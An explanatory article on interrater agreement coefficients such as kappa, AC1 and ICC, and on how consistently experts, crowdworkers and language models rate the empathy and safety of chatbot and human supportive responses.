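AC1 isn't quite right even if we accept its model. In *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*, Westover, Westover and Westover (2024) consider raters who are always right on easy cases and flip a coin on hard ones. Suppose half the cases are hard and the right answer to every easy case is "yes". The raters agree on 75% of cases, including 25% by luck, so the true coefficient is 0.67. Gwet's formula puts chance agreement at 37.5%, so AC1 is 0.60.

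Westover and colleagues derive a better estimate for this model, setting chance agreement equal to the observed rate of disagreement. For yes-or-no ratings, the corrected coefficient then depends only on percent agreement. It may be a sound estimate of how often raters guess, but it can't distinguish raters who find the rare bad answers from raters who say "yes" to everything.

AC1 has a similar limitation in the ten-response example. The table also includes the Brennan–Prediger coefficient, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories, or 20% here. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* describes this coefficient.

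| | System A | System B | Both systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Brennan–Prediger | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| AC1 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

AC1 is slightly higher within each system than across both systems combined, even though responses from the same system are much harder to tell apart. That is reasonable for a measure of how often raters gave the same score for good reason, but not for a measure of whether their scores distinguish the responses.

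Researchers also shouldn't apply kappa's labels to AC1. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), a study of psychiatric diagnoses that Gwet co-wrote, applied Landis and Koch's bands to AC1, and many later papers did the same. Vach and Gerke object because AC1 is usually higher than kappa, often by a lot. They say researchers are under pressure to switch coefficients and keep the labels, which they describe as "whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also advises against using the labels for AC1.

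### A low kappa can still be informative

Lopsided scores alone don't justify dismissing a low kappa as an artefact, as some researchers do. When raters agree on 95% of responses and kappa is near zero, the data contain no evidence that the raters can tell good responses from bad ones. They might be able to, but this set of responses is a poor test of that ability.

Kappa can also separate cases that percent agreement and AC1 can't. In Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Demo*, three language models labelled chatbot answers to mental health questions according to whether they suggested lab tests or a specialist. Very few did. Two pairs of models had almost identical agreement:

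| Models compared | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Qwen | 96.22% | 0.000 |
| OLMo and Qwen | 96.24% | 0.375 |

AC1 would be about 0.96 for both pairs. Only kappa shows that OLMo and Qwen tended to pick out the same answers while Llama and Qwen did not. Liu and colleagues interpret the low kappa values as evidence that the models disagreed about which answers belonged in the rare category.

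Suppose the 125 cases in Gwet's example were chatbot answers and "yes" meant safe. Rater A called 98% safe and Rater B called 96% safe, so their estimates of the overall safety rate are similar. But if a hospital wanted to find and remove the unsafe answers, these ratings would be useless, because the raters didn't agree on a single unsafe answer.

Researchers can test whether raters recognise obviously dangerous answers by planting some. If we added 25 such answers to the 125 and both raters caught all of them, kappa would rise from −0.03 to 0.85. This rise wouldn't show that the raters could judge the original 125 any better, so researchers should report agreement on the planted answers separately.

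## How much do people agree when they rate empathy?

Published figures for agreement on empathy range from below zero to almost 0.9. Some of that spread comes from the choice of coefficient, and much of it from what researchers ask raters to judge. People agree well about whether a message asks a question or gives advice, but they usually agree less about whether it shows understanding.

### Three experts and 200 conversations

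The most detailed evidence comes from *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, by Aakriti Kumar and colleagues. They collected 200 text conversations in which one side describes a personal problem and the other offers support. People wrote all the supportive messages, so the results apply to AI responses only by analogy.

The conversations came from four datasets, 50 from each, and each dataset has its own set of rating questions:

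| Question set | Number of questions | Scale | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | 3 | 1 to 5 | 0.28 to 0.53 |
| EPITOME | 3 | None, weak or strong | 0.29 to 0.76 |
| Perceived Empathy | 9 | 1 to 7 | 0.55 to 0.77 |
| Lend an Ear | 6 | 1 to 5 | 0.39 to 0.70 |

Three communication specialists, all co-authors of the paper, answered the relevant questions about every conversation, giving 1,050 ratings each. Kumar and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa with quadratic weights for each pair of specialists. The values ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The table uses the middle value of the three pairs for each question.

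The paper's text puts six of the 21 questions in the "fair" band, but only three fall there by their middle values: fluency (0.28), "Interpretations" (0.29) and validating emotions (0.39). On seven questions, at least one pair of experts had a kappa below 0.40.

These values would probably be lower as plain Fleiss' kappas, just as 0.67 fell to 0.30 without quadratic weights in the ten-response example. The question most like those in chatbot studies comes from Empathetic Dialogues and asks, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether the replies showed an understanding of the person's feelings. The three pairs of experts had weighted kappas of 0.51, 0.53 and 0.62 for that question. A Fleiss' kappa for the same ratings could easily have been in the "fair" range.

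The experts, however, had only a brief overview of each question set and didn't practise together, so Kumar and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound on what experts could achieve. They cite earlier research in which trained raters, using a different framework for supportive conversations, reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73.

### Visible behaviour and inferred understanding

Two questions in EPITOME can be compared directly because the same experts answered both about the same conversations on the same three-point scale. The experts' median kappa was 0.76 for "Explorations" (whether the response tries to explore the other person's experiences and feelings) and 0.29 for "Interpretations" (whether the response communicates an understanding of those experiences and feelings).

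A rater can usually answer the first question by looking for a phrase in the text, such as "How long has this been going on?" For the second, the rater has to decide what the writer understood and whether the words convey it, because there is no equivalent phrase to look for. One rater may accept a sympathetic generalisation that another finds empty.

The questions in Lend an Ear follow the same pattern. Agreement was high on whether the supporter turned the conversation to themselves (0.70), encouraged their partner to say more (0.69) or gave unsolicited advice (0.69). It was lower on whether they dismissed their partner's emotions (0.49), demonstrated understanding (0.43) or validated emotions (0.39).

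There is similar evidence for AI responses. In Rein and colleagues' DistressBench study, Fleiss' kappa was much higher for giving useful resources (0.77) than for showing compassion (0.46) or recognising distress (0.33). Lopsided answers can't explain much of that gap, because the chatbots met broadly similar shares of the criteria for all three.

*Evaluating the Competence of AI Chatbots in Answering Patient-Oriented Frequently Asked Questions*, the jaw-surgery study, reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.931 among surgeons rating "clinical appropriateness." The surgeons only had to say whether the chatbot appropriately advised the patient to see a professional, which required less judgment than the term suggests.

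The distinction doesn't explain every result. Fluency is a property of the visible text, yet it had the lowest median of all 21 questions. Perhaps most of the messages were about equally fluent, which would lower kappa for the reasons given in the last section. The experts also agreed fairly well on whether a reply would make someone feel understood (0.60) or validated (0.65), though both questions require guessing another person's reaction.

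Those two questions are among the nine in Perceived Empathy, and the experts may have answered all nine in much the same way. For eight of them, Kumar and colleagues could predict more than 90% of the variance in the ratings from the answers to the other questions. The experts could therefore have agreed on "understood" and "validated" because they shared a general impression of the reply, without distinguishing between the two qualities.

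Agreement on "Interpretations" was low overall, but it varied between pairs of experts. Experts 2 and 3 had a kappa of 0.62 with each other, but Expert 1 had only 0.26 with Expert 2 and 0.29 with Expert 3. Apparently, Experts 2 and 3 shared a standard for what counts as communicating understanding, and Expert 1 applied a different one.

*Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* is a counterexample. Human raters and a language model scored therapists' remarks, and agreement between people and the model was highest for interpretation (ICC 0.749), just ahead of exploration (0.732). It was lowest for emotional reactions (0.601), and the human raters also agreed relatively little with each other on these. The paper suggests that emotional reactions require more subjective inference. That is plausible, but Kumar and colleagues explain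 low agreement on interpretations in much the same way, so the explanation is easier to apply once the results are known than to use for predicting which question will have the lowest agreement.

Asking only about visible behaviour also has a drawback. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025), trained research assistants scored answers from ChatGPT and from physicians on 13 elements, including reassurance, collaborative language and medical jargon. Five or six assistants scored each answer, and the researchers describe the assistants' reliability as excellent for every element. Separately, 1,454 members of the public each read one answer and rated its overall empathy.

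Combinations of the 13 elements explained 62% of the variance in the public's ratings of physicians' answers, but only 22% for ChatGPT's. Some of the unexplained variance must be random variation among members of the public. But a researcher who replaced the overall question with a checklist might get better agreement and still miss much of what readers of chatbot answers mean by empathy.

### Crowdworkers and language models

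Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. They compared the average crowd rating with the median of the three experts' ratings. The median kappa across the 21 questions was 0.33, well below the 0.58 between experts.

In one conversation from Lend an Ear, for example, a supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everybody has. One crowdworker agreed, but another thought it validated the person's emotions, a third that it encouraged elaboration, and a fourth that it demonstrated understanding.

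The crowdworkers also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Quadratic kappa counts a difference in leniency as disagreement, so some of the gap may come from more lenient scoring rather than a different view of which messages were better.

The crowdworkers who scored EPITOME had up to an hour of training, but on "Explorations" they still agreed less with the experts (kappa 0.51) than the experts agreed with each other (0.76). They did better on whether a response expressed warmth or concern, where their kappa with the experts was 0.70 and the median kappa among the experts was 0.53.

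The experts agreed best with one another, but that doesn't prove they were right about how the messages came across. In the Perceived Empathy dataset, the people who had shared their problems also rated the replies they received. On the six questions that allow a comparison, the crowd's median kappa with these people was 0.33 and the experts' was 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suggest that both the crowd and the people seeking support may have rated generously out of politeness, which would make their ratings more alike than their judgments.

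Language models' ratings were closer to the experts' ratings than the crowd's were. The median Krippendorff's alpha among three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) was 0.6. Gemini's median kappa with the experts' median rating was 0.60, slightly above the 0.58 between pairs of experts.

This comparison favours Gemini because the median of three experts is a steadier target than one expert's rating, and because Gemini's instructions included three examples with expert scores from each dataset. Gemini did worse on the single overall empathy question in Empathetic Dialogues, with a kappa of 0.35, than on most of the narrower questions.

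*Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) repeated the exercise on the six Lend an Ear questions with another model, gpt-oss-120b. The model's mean kappa was 0.58, compared with 0.52 to 0.58 for pairs of experts. Its kappa was lowest for dismissing emotions (0.35) and demonstrating understanding (0.44), and the experts also agreed less on these questions than on most of the others.

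### Reported agreement in studies of AI responses

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report how well people agreed when they rated the empathy of AI responses. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, the Lagos study, is the largest of those that report a Fleiss' kappa for empathy on a five-point scale. Its 36 health workers wrote 540 answers with help from ChatGPT-3.5 and 540 without it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 300 answers about diabetic eye disease from six chatbots for *Large language models as sources of diabetic retinopathy patient education*. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) compared replies from two small dialogue systems.

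The table also includes studies from earlier sections. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Study | Raters | Scale | Coefficient | Agreement on empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagos study, answers written with GPT | 4 clinicians | 1 to 5 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.56 (0.30 to 0.70) |
| Lagos study, answers written without GPT | 4 clinicians | 1 to 5 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.61 (0.38 to 0.73) |
| Rein and colleagues | 3 clinicians | Yes or no | Fleiss' kappa | 0.46 for compassion, 0.33 for recognising distress |
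| *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* | 3 annotators | Reply A, reply B or a tie | Fleiss' kappa | 0.06 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 per message, from a pool of 37 | Yes or no | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.11 |
| Chen and colleagues | 5 physicians | 1 to 5 | ICC, single rater | 0.81 (0.78 to 0.84) |
| Jaw-surgery study | 3 surgeons | 1 to 5 | ICC | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.75) |
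| Yu and colleagues | 5 clinicians | 1 to 5 | ICC, single rater | 0.55 |
| Gerhardinger and colleagues | 8 clinicians | Five levels of agreement | ICC | −0.18 |

The only "fair" Fleiss' kappa in the table is 0.33, for recognising distress. Recognising distress is one part of empathy, so this value doesn't measure agreement on empathy as a whole.

The intervals for empathy in the Lagos study are wide enough to include "fair" agreement in both rows. Such wide intervals are surprising with 540 answers of each kind, and the interval for accuracy was much narrower (0.52 to 0.66 for the answers written with GPT). The clinicians could mark empathy as "not applicable", which may have left fewer complete sets of scores. But they had the same option for safety, which also had a narrower interval, so this could be the whole explanation only if they used the option much more for empathy.

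Raters may well differ over which questions call for empathy. In *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (2026), people read patients' questions without any answers and judged whether each called for an empathetic reply. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.46. A rater who thinks a question is purely factual may be satisfied with a neutral reply that another rater would call cold.

The value of 0.06 comes from a comparison between a new system and the older one it was built on. Three annotators chose the better of two replies, or a tie, for each of 100 conversations. By majority vote, the new system won 48% of the comparisons on empathy and lost 37%, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.278). The paper attributes the low kappa to how subjective such preferences are. It may also be low because the systems are similar, since annotators who see little difference between two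 replies have little basis for making the same choice.

### Is empathy the hardest quality to agree on?

We might expect raters to agree least on empathy, since they can check accuracy against a medical guideline. To test this, we need to compare agreement on different qualities within the same study, where the same people scored the same responses.

Three other recent studies make this possible: *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*; *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, on vegetarian and vegan diets; and *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, on vitamin D deficiency in children. In the table below, all the safety figures are Fleiss' kappas. The empathy and accuracy figures are Fleiss' kappas in the Lagos study and single-rater ICCs in the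 others.

| Study | Empathy | Accuracy | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagos, with GPT | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Lagos, without GPT | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Diabetic kidney disease | 0.552 | 0.647 | 0.854 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.807 | 0.837 | 0.581 |
| Lung cancer | 0.881 | 0.887 | 0.893 |
| Vegetarian and vegan diets | 0.882 | 0.875 | 0.823 |
| Vitamin D deficiency | 0.876 | 0.901 | 0.842 |

Agreement was usually slightly lower for empathy than for accuracy, but the gap was under 0.05 in every row except diabetic kidney disease. In the nutrition study, agreement was slightly higher for empathy.

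Safety had the lowest kappa of the six qualities in the Lagos study, for both kinds of answer. Most safety scores were 4s and 5s, which raises the agreement expected by chance, while empathy scores were more spread out. But the intervals for safety and empathy overlap considerably, so the study can't establish that clinicians really agreed less about safety. It shows no sign of the much lower agreement on empathy that many readers would expect.

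The coefficient for safety can also be low even when raters rarely disagree. Chen and colleagues classified about 90% of their chatbots' answers as safe. If the physicians' individual verdicts were split roughly the same way, a kappa of 0.581 would mean that pairs of physicians agreed on about 92% of answers. The study's single-rater ICC for empathy was higher, at 0.807, but physicians scoring from 1 to 5 almost certainly gave identical scores less than 92% of the time.

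The jaw surgeons agreed more about empathy (ICC 0.641) than about the overall quality of the answers (0.338). The paper suggests that judging an answer's accuracy and comprehensiveness may be inherently subjective, as people often say about judging empathy. But the surgeons also had more variation in empathy to detect. The chatbots' median scores ranged from 3.5 to 5 for empathy, but only from 4 to 4.5 for quality.

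Even in the studies with the worst agreement, raters agreed less on at least one other quality than on empathy. In the comparison of two dialogue systems, kappa was 0.064 for empathy, 0.040 for relevance and −0.013 for overall quality. Gerhardinger and colleagues got an ICC of −0.175 for empathy, −0.180 for clarity and only 0.021 for completeness. These differences are too small to matter. Agreement was low for every quality, so the vagueness of the word "empathy" can't be the main reason.

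Raters can also have "fair" agreement on questions unrelated to empathy. In *Quality and Readability of ChatGPT Performance on Parkinson's Disease*, raters judged whether ChatGPT's answers to multiple-choice medical questions were right or wrong, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.302. In *Quality and Dependability of ChatGPT and DingXiangYuan Forums for Remote Orthopedic Consultations* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), three orthopaedic surgeons scored answers on seven criteria, none of them empathy. Agreement was "fair" on six criteria for doctors' answers and on three for ChatGPT's. Most answers in both studies got good marks, and this skew may have lowered some of the kappas.

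### Why the values can't be ranked

The eye doctors' ICC of 0.81 and the Lagos clinicians' kappa of 0.56 are different coefficients, so the difference between them doesn't mean that the eye doctors agreed better about empathy. In the ten-response example, the same ratings gave a Fleiss' kappa of 0.30 and an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.70, which is a larger gap.

Two studies can use the same coefficient and still not be comparable. Chen et al. and Yu et al. each had five trained clinicians score six chatbots from 1 to 5 on closely related complications of diabetes, and each measured agreement with a single-rater ICC. The ICC for empathy was 0.81 in one study and 0.55 in the other. The studies used different questions, answers, scoring guides and clinicians, and we can't tell from the coefficients alone which of these differences mattered.

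The nutrition study raises a different doubt because its six ICCs all fall between 0.872 and 0.882, even though they cover tasks as different as judging empathy and checking whether an answer names its sources. In most of the other studies, agreement varied much more from one quality to another. Readers would need the individual scores to understand why it was so uniform here.

Researchers also define empathy differently. In the studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, Armbruster and colleagues asked how "empathetic or friendly" a response was, Ayers and colleagues asked about "empathy or bedside manner", and Guo and colleagues asked about compassion. Chen and colleagues (2024), a different team from the eye doctors, asked raters to score emotional and cognitive empathy separately. A brisk but friendly answer could score well on "empathetic or friendly" and badly on compassion.

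The raters in those studies were just as varied. Five of the 15 studies used only health professionals, one used medical students, and another used a psychology undergraduate and a trainee psychologist. Several others combined professionals with laypeople or with people standing in for patients. Similar specialists may agree with each other more closely than a mixed panel would because of their shared training, whether or not patients would agree with them.

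Published values may also be higher than is typical. Most of the 15 studies reported no test of reliability, and researchers who calculate a low figure have a reason to leave it out. Others reported one figure for several qualities, as Kremer and colleagues did with their single-rater ICC, so readers can't tell how well the raters agreed on empathy. Some researchers do report low figures, and Gerhardinger and colleagues even published a negative ICC. But nobody knows how many leave them out, so an average of the published values would be a poor estimate of how well people usually agree about empathy.

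## Is the disagreement error or a real difference of judgment?

Disagreement between raters is usually part error and part real difference of judgment, and kappa can't separate the two. If two raters give a response a 2 and a 4, kappa falls by the same amount whether one of them misread the response or they have different ideas of what empathy requires. In *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* (2008), Krippendorff points out that most agreement measures don't distinguish systematic from random disagreement. Finding the cause takes other evidence, such as repeated ratings or interviews with the raters.

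### Five causes of low agreement

| Cause | What it looks like in the scores | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A rater gives the same response different scores on different days, or fails obvious test items | Attention checks, shorter sessions, new raters |
| Unclear instructions | Raters split on one question, according to how they read its wording | Rewriting the question or the scoring guide |
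| Ambiguous responses | Disagreement is concentrated on certain responses, whoever rates them | More context, though some ambiguity will remain |
| Rater severity | One rater scores lower than the others by a similar amount throughout | Training, or a statistical adjustment |
| Different standards | Raters value different things, and each does so consistently | Choosing one standard, which means overruling somebody |

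The most direct way to check for careless or inconsistent raters is to have them rate the same items again. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged how similar two responses were. Some pairs reappeared after a long delay with the responses in reverse order. Other pairs contained two identical responses, which an attentive rater should notice.

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement, cites a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that people contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Two raters with exactly the same views who were each this inconsistent would also disagree with each other about 25% of the time. Only disagreement beyond the raters' own inconsistency is evidence that their views differ.

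Researchers can adjust for severity with a many-facet Rasch model. The version in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which covers ratings of summaries, is

log(probability of score c + 1 / probability of score c) = quality of the summary − severity of the rater − difficulty of the question − threshold for that step

A rater whose severity is 0.7 higher than another's has about half the odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores, for every summary and every question. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) fitted models of this kind to ratings of hate speech and found that language models differed systematically from people in severity.

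Unclear instructions and ambiguous texts are harder to tell apart. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared labels from 13 language models with people's labels and found much less agreement between models and people on texts that people had already disagreed about. The paper attributes much of this disagreement to ambiguity in the text or in the instructions, but the comparison can't separate the two. Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, propose collecting the ratings again, under the same conditions or different ones, to see what changes. If researchers change only the instructions and agreement rises, the original instructions caused at least some of the disagreement.

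If raters disagree because they apply different standards, each person's ratings should show a stable pattern. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), each participant rated 30 emotional scenarios on 17 dimensions. The average of about 3.7 raters had a reliability of 0.441, which implies only about 0.18 for one rater. When the researchers split each participant's scenarios into two halves, the person's rating patterns in the two halves correlated at 0.659. The raters therefore disagreed a lot, but largely in ways that were consistent for each person.

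Another check is to ask raters to defend their answers. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators explained their labels and later judged whether those labels and explanations were valid. A label is probably a mistake if the annotator who gave it later rejects it, and more likely to reflect a real difference in interpretation if they still defend it.

### What people disagree about in AI responses

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two collections of paired AI responses. In MultiPref, four people compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs. Preferences conflicted on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Quadratic weighted kappa was only 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

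Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and assigned each one or more causes. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 44% in the HelpSteer2 sample. Errors in the responses, which one annotator might notice and another miss, contributed to only 14% and 24%, respectively. They conclude that most of the disagreement came from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes.

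That is good evidence that people want different things from a chatbot, but it probably understates how much of the disagreement comes from carelessness. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators. Almost any two responses differ in length or layout, so a careless choice can look like a preference for the shorter one. Three of the researchers labelled the causes independently and reached only "moderate" agreement, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

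### Agreement rises with raters' confidence

A study of suicide risk offers clearer evidence that some texts are simply harder to judge. Holley, Daly and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*, gave five clinicians 125 invented patient journal entries, which a GPT model had written. The clinicians classed each entry as no, low, moderate or high risk, then rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Fleiss' kappa was 0.54 overall, but it depended heavily on how confident the clinicians were on average:

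| Mean confidence | Entries | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Below 7.5 | 42 | 0.12 |
| 7.5 to just under 8.5 | 62 | 0.63 |
| 8.5 or higher | 21 | 1.0 |

The same clinicians followed the same instructions throughout, so a fixed difference in how harshly they rated can't easily explain a rise in agreement from 0.12 to 1.0. The entries themselves must have affected how much the clinicians agreed.

The clinicians may also have disagreed on ambiguous entries because they applied different standards. Holley and colleagues deliberately kept the instructions minimal and let the clinicians assess risk in their own way. Every reasonable method leads to the same answer on a clear entry, but cautious and less cautious clinicians can disagree about a vague one.

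Restricted range may account for some of the drop, if most of the uncertain entries were low or moderate risk. The texts were also patients' words, not a chatbot's replies, so the three kappas may not carry over to ratings of empathy. But researchers studying AI responses could also ask raters how confident they are, with little extra effort. If confident raters still disagreed, ambiguous responses would be an unlikely explanation.

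### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that low agreement reflects real differences of judgment. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 of them. Three psychiatrists scored all 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written each response.

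The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the scoring guide, practising on other examples and discussing their differences. Agreement was still poor:

| Quality | Single-rater ICC | Krippendorff's alpha | Mean, A | Mean, B | Mean, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
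| Seriousness of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and found that each had a different clinical outlook. Psychiatrist A put safety first and generally passed responses that avoided active harm. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought a safe answer could fail if it was so cold that the user closed the chat. Psychiatrist C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot usually can't know.

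The psychiatrists' outlooks differed most on boundaries, meaning how clearly a response stated the AI's limits and advised professional help. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses (92%) a score of 2 and reported giving high scores only when a response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

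Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement was principled, and that further discussion could settle it only if one of the experts gave up a clinical philosophy. They add that disagreement was greatest where the stakes were highest. Scores for responses about suicidal thoughts differed from the three-rater average by 0.598 points on average, compared with 0.461 for responses about ADHD. The scores don't fit this claim exactly, because disagreement was slightly higher for hallucinations (0.602).

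### Severity alone can make alpha negative

Some of the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The alpha for boundaries is −0.203, clearly below zero (95% interval −0.244 to −0.160). Jafari and colleagues attribute this to the other psychiatrists systematically scoring low when one scored high. But alpha, like Fleiss' kappa, can be negative just because one rater is more generous, as with Raters 1 and 4 in the ten-response example. The negative value therefore doesn't show that the psychiatrists ranked the responses in opposite orders, as that explanation suggests.

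Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, shows that Krippendorff's alpha for interval data is the intraclass correlation from a model with an effect for each response but none for each rater. Any difference in how harshly raters score therefore counts as disagreement about the response.

The invented scores below come from three raters whose means are 3.8, 3.5 and 2.1, close to the psychiatrists' means for boundaries.

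| Responses | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 to 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 to 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 and 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

No two raters put any pair of responses in opposite orders, but ordinal alpha is −0.24 and the single-rater ICC is 0.06, not far from the −0.203 and 0.087 in the real study.

The study's own ICC for boundaries is also evidence against the raters having ranked the responses in opposite orders. This ICC is positive only if raters' scores tend to rise and fall together, on average across all pairs of raters, and its interval of 0.051 to 0.123 excludes zero. The psychiatrists agreed slightly about which responses handled boundaries better, though they disagreed widely about how good any of them were.

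When Psychiatrist A gave a response a 4 for boundaries, Psychiatrist C gave it a 2 in 96% of cases (163 of 170). Jafari and colleagues treat this as a sign of fundamentally different standards. But C gave a 2 to 92% of all the responses, so the figure would have been about 92% even if the two psychiatrists' scores had been unrelated.

The scoring guide may also have contributed to the disagreement. For boundaries, it describes a 2 as having no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment plans, while a 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role. A response that recommends seeing a doctor, offers no diagnosis and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. C may have taken "no disclaimer" literally, in which case better wording could have closed some of the gap even if the raters' views stayed the same.

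### Evidence that the psychiatrists' standards differed

Jafari and colleagues also appear to have misread the harm scores. They take C's high scores to mean that C saw the most potential harm, which would fit a generally critical outlook. But a 5 in the scoring guide means no foreseeable harm, so C saw the least harm of the three.

Correcting this makes their main conclusion more convincing. A generally severe rater would tend to score low on everything. Rater C was by far the strictest on boundaries and empathy but the most lenient on harm, where rater B was the strictest. The Rasch model described earlier has one severity value for each rater, so it can't produce that pattern.

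The psychiatrists also related the qualities to one another differently. The correlation between scores for empathy and boundaries was 0.397 for A, 0.901 for B and 0.051 for C. Severity can't explain this, because subtracting a constant from all of someone's scores doesn't change the correlations. C's correlation is low partly because C gave so many 2s, which left little variation to correlate, but that doesn't explain the difference between A and B. Unlike A, B apparently treated the two qualities as almost the same thing.

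The interviews fit the boundaries scores well. A psychiatrist who rewards only explicit reminders, and who was surprised to find so few, would probably give mostly low scores. The interviews fit the scores for other qualities less well. For example, a general concern for cultural context doesn't explain why C's mean for correctness was almost the same as B's.

The interviews also took place after the ratings, and people can often find good reasons for choices they have already made. Nobody scored the same response twice, so we don't know how often each psychiatrist would have disagreed with their own earlier scores. An ICC of 0.204 for empathy could reflect a good deal of this inconsistency as well as any difference in philosophy.

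Three raters can't show how common each outlook is among psychiatrists. With one person for each outlook, the study also can't separate the outlook from the person, since another safety-first psychiatrist might have scored quite differently from A. Jafari and colleagues call their result an "existence proof" and say that it needs replication. The evidence for principled disagreement is persuasive for boundaries, where the scores and interviews match, and suggestive for empathy. For the other qualities, it is unclear how much of the disagreement was principled.

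### The case for averaging disagreement away

Many researchers assume that each response has one correct label and that raters sometimes get it wrong. Xu and Jurgens trace this approach to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene, which estimates the correct labels and each rater's error rates together. A typical version starts from the majority vote, uses it to estimate how often each rater makes each kind of mistake, and then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to the more accurate raters. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates barely change.

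The best argument for this approach is that a lot of disagreement is error. If raters contradict themselves a quarter of the time, a researcher who keeps every score as a perspective also keeps many mistakes. Researchers can also call low agreement a diversity of views to excuse poor instructions or inattentive raters.

An average can also be useful when raters' standards differ. Suppose a hospital wants to know which of two chatbots its patients would find more empathetic overall. The mean score from a representative group of patients is the right figure to use, even if no patient agrees with it exactly. More raters would make that mean more dependable.

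Most studies have too few raters to show how common a dissenting view is. If one of three raters dissents, that rater might represent a third of the population or almost nobody. Knowing more about the raters doesn't always explain why they disagree. Xu and Jurgens report that group identity can influence judgments of toxicity, but that demographic traits don't consistently explain disagreement on less socially charged tasks.

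### The case for keeping the spread of judgments

In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. Two readers may judge the same long answer differently without either making a mistake, because one finds it reassuring and the other finds it exhausting.

If all disagreement were random error around one correct answer, collecting more ratings should make that answer steadily clearer. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement persisted as the number of ratings grew, and noise alone couldn't account for it.

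An average can also be a score that no rater agrees with, as in the earlier apology example. If A gives a response a 4 for boundaries and C gives it a 2, the average is 3. In Jafari and colleagues' scoring guide, a 3 means that the response has a partial disclaimer but is still slightly too directive.

Jafari and colleagues call averaging raters' scores a policy choice. Strict boundaries may stop people from relying too much on a chatbot, but they may also drive away people who have no other support. Averaging produces a compromise between these risks that nobody has argued for. The researchers would prefer raters to state their clinical outlook before they start, so that a study can report scores for each outlook. They would also send the most disputed responses for human review.

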